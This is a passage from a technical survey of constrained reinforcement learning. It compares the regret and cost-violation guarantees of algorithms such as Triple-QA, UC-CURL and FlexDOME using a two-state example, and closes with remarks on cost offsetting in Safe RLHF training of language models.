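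Zheng and Ratliff tested the algorithm on a problem with one state and two actions, where the best policy takes the costlier action 75% of the time. On average, the agent never took that action more than 75% of the time. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) object in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the assumptions are too strong for the approach to be practical. The guarantee also covers only the policies' long-run averages. Even if all policies mix quickly, the realised cost regret can still be of order √T, because of chance and because the agent changes policy about √T times.

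### Slack fixed before the run

Wei, Liu and Ying (2022), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, need neither known transitions nor a safe policy, but they assume an ergodic model. Their algorithm, Triple-QA, is model-free, which means that the agent never estimates transition probabilities. For each state-action pair it stores one value for reward and one for cost, and it keeps a running total Z of past overspending. At each step it takes the action with the highest

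reward value − (Z/η) × cost value,

where η is a scaling factor, so Z/η acts as the multiplier. After every T^(2/3) steps, the agent adds the estimated average cost minus τ − ε to Z, where ε is the slack. If the result is negative, it sets Z to zero.

The agent stores the two values as discounted totals so that it can update them after every step with a standard method. The discount factor of 1 − T^(−1/6) distorts the averages by up to T^(−1/6) times the span, and the slack is of the same order. Over T steps, both effects add up to order T^(5/6), the rate of the reward regret. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that the later T^(4/5) bound for policies with adjustable parameters is better even in small models, though its cost regret is not zero.

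The slack makes the bound on the expected cost regret negative, but only in very long runs. In the two-state model, the theorem's condition requires about 10²⁷ steps. For a million steps, the formula sets the slack at 38, although no cost exceeds 1. The result also covers only the mean over runs. Triple-Q, the original algorithm for tasks with resets, has a stronger guarantee. *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) proves that Triple-Q has zero violation, both in expectation and with high probability, once the number of episodes is large enough.

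### Slack that shrinks during the run

UC-CURL is the optimistic algorithm of Agarwal and colleagues for ergodic models. At the start of an episode at step t, the agent lowers the threshold by

K·√(log t / t),

where K is a constant. The slack has to shrink at about this rate. Errors in the model add up to order √T, and a slack of 1/t would add up to only log T, too little to cover them. A slack of t^(−1/4) would cover them easily but would cost the agent order T^(3/4) in reward. With the rate above, the total slack and the reward regret are both of order √T, up to logarithms.

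The theorem requires K to be proportional to T_M·S·√A, where T_M is the longest expected travel time under any policy. Without the constant of proportionality, K is about 5.7 in the two-state model:

| Step | Slack | Threshold used for planning |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.021 | 0.529 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0024 | 0.5476 |

No policy has an average cost below 0.5, so none can meet the planning threshold during about the first 150,000 steps. A designer who knows the run will last at least a million steps can avoid this by using the slack of 0.021 from the start.

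Agarwal and colleagues tested UC-CURL on a queue in which the agent controls both arrivals and service, with 100 runs of 100,000 steps. A larger K reduced both violations and reward. The agent earned more reward but violated the limits more when it replanned after every step than when it waited for the visits to some state-action pair to double, because an agent that waits keeps its older, larger slack for longer. They call the choice of K a major limitation, because the right value depends on T_M, which the agent doesn't know.

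They state in their abstract that the agent never violates the constraints, but explain in a footnote that it can do so early in learning. They use "zero" to mean that the total violation stays below a constant, as it does for the ergodic algorithm of Chen and colleagues.

| Algorithm | Reward regret | Guarantee on costs | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-UCRL | T^(3/4) | Every policy's average cost is within the threshold, with high probability | Known transitions, a safe baseline |
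| Triple-QA | T^(5/6) | The expected total is within the limit in very long runs | Ergodic model, known bound on the spans |
| UC-CURL | √T | The excess is at most a constant, with high probability | Ergodic model, known T_M |

### How much more data strictness takes

A learner that may exceed the cost limit during training still needs more data if its final policy must meet the limit exactly. For learners with a simulator, this requirement raises Wei, Li and Yang's sample bounds by a factor of 1/m², where m is the margin of a strictly feasible policy. In the two-state model with a permitted error of β = 0.01, the bound rises from 40,000 samples to about 16 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

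The strict version of their algorithm also relies on slack. It lowers the threshold by βm/32 and estimates the average costs of the policies it computes to within βm/128.

The published abstract calls these bounds minimax-optimal. But in a fuller version of the paper, the part of the lower bound that depends on time spent in transient states applies only to learners that sample all state-action pairs equally.

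Ruling out small violations increases the data needed by about the same factor in tasks with resets, even without a simulator. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) considers episodes of L steps with a margin ζ on the total cost of an episode. Its learner needs about SAL³/β² episodes if small violations are allowed and about SAL⁵/(β²ζ²) if they are not. The second number is (L/ζ)² times the first. Since ζ/L is the margin per step, a margin of 0.05 per step multiplies the data needed by 400 in both settings.

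### What zero cost regret permits

A bound on the total excess cost at the end of a run does not limit the excess partway through. Under Chen and colleagues' ergodic algorithm, the excess can reach order √T during the run before the slack cancels it. UC-CURL's slack does not depend on the length of the run, so its bound applies at every step, with a small probability of failure at each one. This limits how far the agent can exceed the cost limit before its costs have fallen below it.

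It does not prevent long runs of high cost after a period of low cost. If the agent in the two-state model takes action 0 for 100,000 steps, its total cost ends up about 5,000 below the limit. It can then take action 1 for about 76,000 steps in a row before the total exceeds the limit.

Rare, severe harms are a separate problem because a regret bound can allow many more of them than the threshold does. The theory assumes costs between 0 and 1, so if a collision is the worst outcome, it has a cost of 1. Suppose the threshold for a vehicle is one collision per 100,000 steps. Over a million steps, the threshold allows ten collisions, but a cost regret of √T allows another thousand, ignoring constant factors. The regret allowance remains larger than the threshold's until 10¹⁰ steps.

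Bounds that depend on the margin m become large for such small limits, because m can't exceed the threshold, which is 0.00001 here. The factor 1/m in many bounds on reward regret is therefore at least 100,000, and the factor 1/m² in the sample bounds is at least 10¹⁰.

In an average, one harm of size 1 also counts the same as a hundred harms of size 0.01. The designer can give larger harms more weight in the cost function, for example by using the square of a queue's length. But a low average squared length does not rule out an occasional very long queue.

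### Counting the excess in every episode

Strong regret counts only the positive part of each episode's regret, so staying below the cost limit in one episode can't offset exceeding it in another. For tasks with resets, Efroni and colleagues prove that two algorithms based on linear programming have strong regret of at most order √K over K episodes.

These algorithms avoid offsetting because, as in UCRL-CMDP, every plan meets the limit in a model that fits the data. The true expected cost can then exceed the limit only through model error. The proof bounds the effect of this error in each episode by a nonnegative amount, so the sum of these amounts also bounds the sum of the positive parts of the excess (expected cost minus the limit). UCRL-CMDP's proof has the same structure, so in ergodic models its T^(2/3) bound also holds for the positive parts of the excess in its policies' average costs,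 though not in the costs incurred at individual steps.

Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed total for their two multiplier-based algorithms. The two-state model shows the difficulty. The agent's best action changes as the multiplier crosses its correct value of 1, so the multiplier can stay close to 1 while the agent keeps switching between a policy that exceeds the limit and one that is too cautious.

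Müller and colleagues stop this switching with regularisation, which rewards the agent for randomising its actions and pulls the multiplier slightly towards zero at every update. The policy then changes smoothly with the multiplier. In the two-state model, the agent takes each action half the time when the multiplier is exactly 1, and action 1 about 37% of the time when it is slightly higher. The agent can settle on this mixture. In their simulations, regret without offsetting was sublinear with regularisation but not without it. Regularisation also moves the solution away from the true optimum, so it has to be weak, and the agent then settles more slowly.

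FlexDOME, the algorithm Zuo, Wang and He (2026) introduce in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, adds a shrinking slack to this method. If episodes under the limit can offset those over it, the total slack only has to exceed the total error. Without offsetting, the slack has to cover the error in every episode from some point on. The error in episode t shrinks as t^(−1/6), so the slack does too. Over T episodes, the slack adds up to a reward regret of order T^(5/6), while the total violation stays constant up to logarithmic factors. That constant includes all violations from the early episodes, when the slack may be too large for any policy to meet the lowered threshold.

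| Work on tasks with resets | Reward regret without offsetting | Violation without offsetting |
|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear programming | √T | √T |
| Müller and colleagues | T^0.93 | T^0.93 |
| Zuo and colleagues | T^(5/6) | Constant |

FlexDOME also has a guarantee for its last policy, whereas many multiplier methods have one only for a policy picked at random from those used in training. With suitable fixed settings, after about 1/ε⁴ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, FlexDOME's last policy has a reward within order ε of the best and doesn't violate the constraints.

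Zuo and colleagues tested it on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and episodes of 5 steps. When the thresholds were random, it kept violations near zero, while those of two competing methods kept growing. But they multiplied the slack by 0.00001 because the theoretical value made the agent too cautious, so the guarantee does not cover the version they tested.

Roy and Das (2026), in *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study tasks with resets where the costs can change adversarially between episodes. They obtain bounds of order √T on both regret and violation, without letting costs below the limit offset costs above it, and they do not need a strictly feasible policy.

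### Limits at every step or in every run

The 2023 paper *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* concerns a limit that applies at every step. Such a limit may be impossible to meet. In the two-state model, for example, no policy can avoid state 2 for long, and every step there has a cost of 1.

An agent that does not know an action's cost may have to take the action to find out, even if a safe policy exists. Liu and colleagues note that strict limits therefore often require extra assumptions. One is that costs follow a regular pattern, so the agent can judge an action before trying it. Another is that the agent knows a safe action in every state.

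Most work on average costs assumes that the costs are known. The agent can then rule out costly actions from the start, but it may still enter a state where every action is too costly. To be certain of avoiding such states, it has to know which transitions are possible, however unlikely.

A limit can also apply to the total cost of every run, so that it holds with probability one (almost surely). Sauté RL aims for this by tracking the remaining budget in tasks with resets. In the two-state model, meeting such a limit is again impossible for any useful budget. An agent that starts in state 2 stays there for n steps with probability 0.5^(n−1), at a total cost of n. The probability is tiny for large n but never zero, so no budget below n is certain to be enough.

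A limit on the long-run average is easier to guarantee in every run. In an ergodic model, the running average cost under a stationary policy approaches the policy's average cost with probability one. This can fail in the example of the two rooms joined by an open door, where the agent tosses a coin and then stays in one room forever.

### Limits on discounted cost

Many practical methods limit discounted cost instead. Yu, Bae and Lee cite a 2024 result by Agnihotri and others that this does not necessarily keep average cost within the same limit. For example, suppose that in the two-room problem each step in the right room has a cost of 1, and the left room and the crossing are free. The agent starts in the left room, leaves it with probability 0.001 per step, and then stays in the right room forever.

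The policy's average cost is 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, its discounted cost is only 0.09 after multiplying by 1 − 0.99 to put it on the same scale. The policy therefore meets a discounted limit of 0.1 even though its average cost is ten times that limit.

The gap between the two measures is at most 1 − γ times the span of the bias function for cost, where γ is the discount factor. This bound lets Triple-QA use discounted values for an average-cost problem. In the example the span is 1,000, so a discount factor of 0.99 is far too low. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 with this bound would require a factor of 0.99999.

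### Where average limits fit

An average is a good measure when the total matters and low costs make up for high ones. An operator who pays for electricity cares about total consumption, and using less power later can offset using more now. Delay in radio transmission, which Yu, Bae and Lee also use as an example, can work the same way. In Singh and colleagues' radio queue, an average of 4.5 packets with 0.55 arrivals per step corresponds to an average delay of about 8 steps, if no packets are lost.

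Wear fits this description if damage is proportional to use, as when a part lasts for a fixed number of operations, but not if a short overload causes lasting damage. Zuo and colleagues give the examples of power grids, where repeated violations cause mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations can do irreversible harm.

Language models can also be trained with a limit on expected cost. In Safe RLHF, a 2023 method by Dai and others, people compare answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. One model learns a reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learns a cost from the harmlessness comparisons. Training then maximises expected reward, using a multiplier to keep expected cost below a threshold.

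The regret bounds for average costs do not apply to this training, because every prompt starts a new episode. A regret bound would also count violations during training, when the answers need not reach users, and would measure them with a learned cost that may be wrong. Offsetting is a problem here too. Safe RLHF gives harmless answers negative costs, so very safe answers to some prompts can make up for harmful answers to others.
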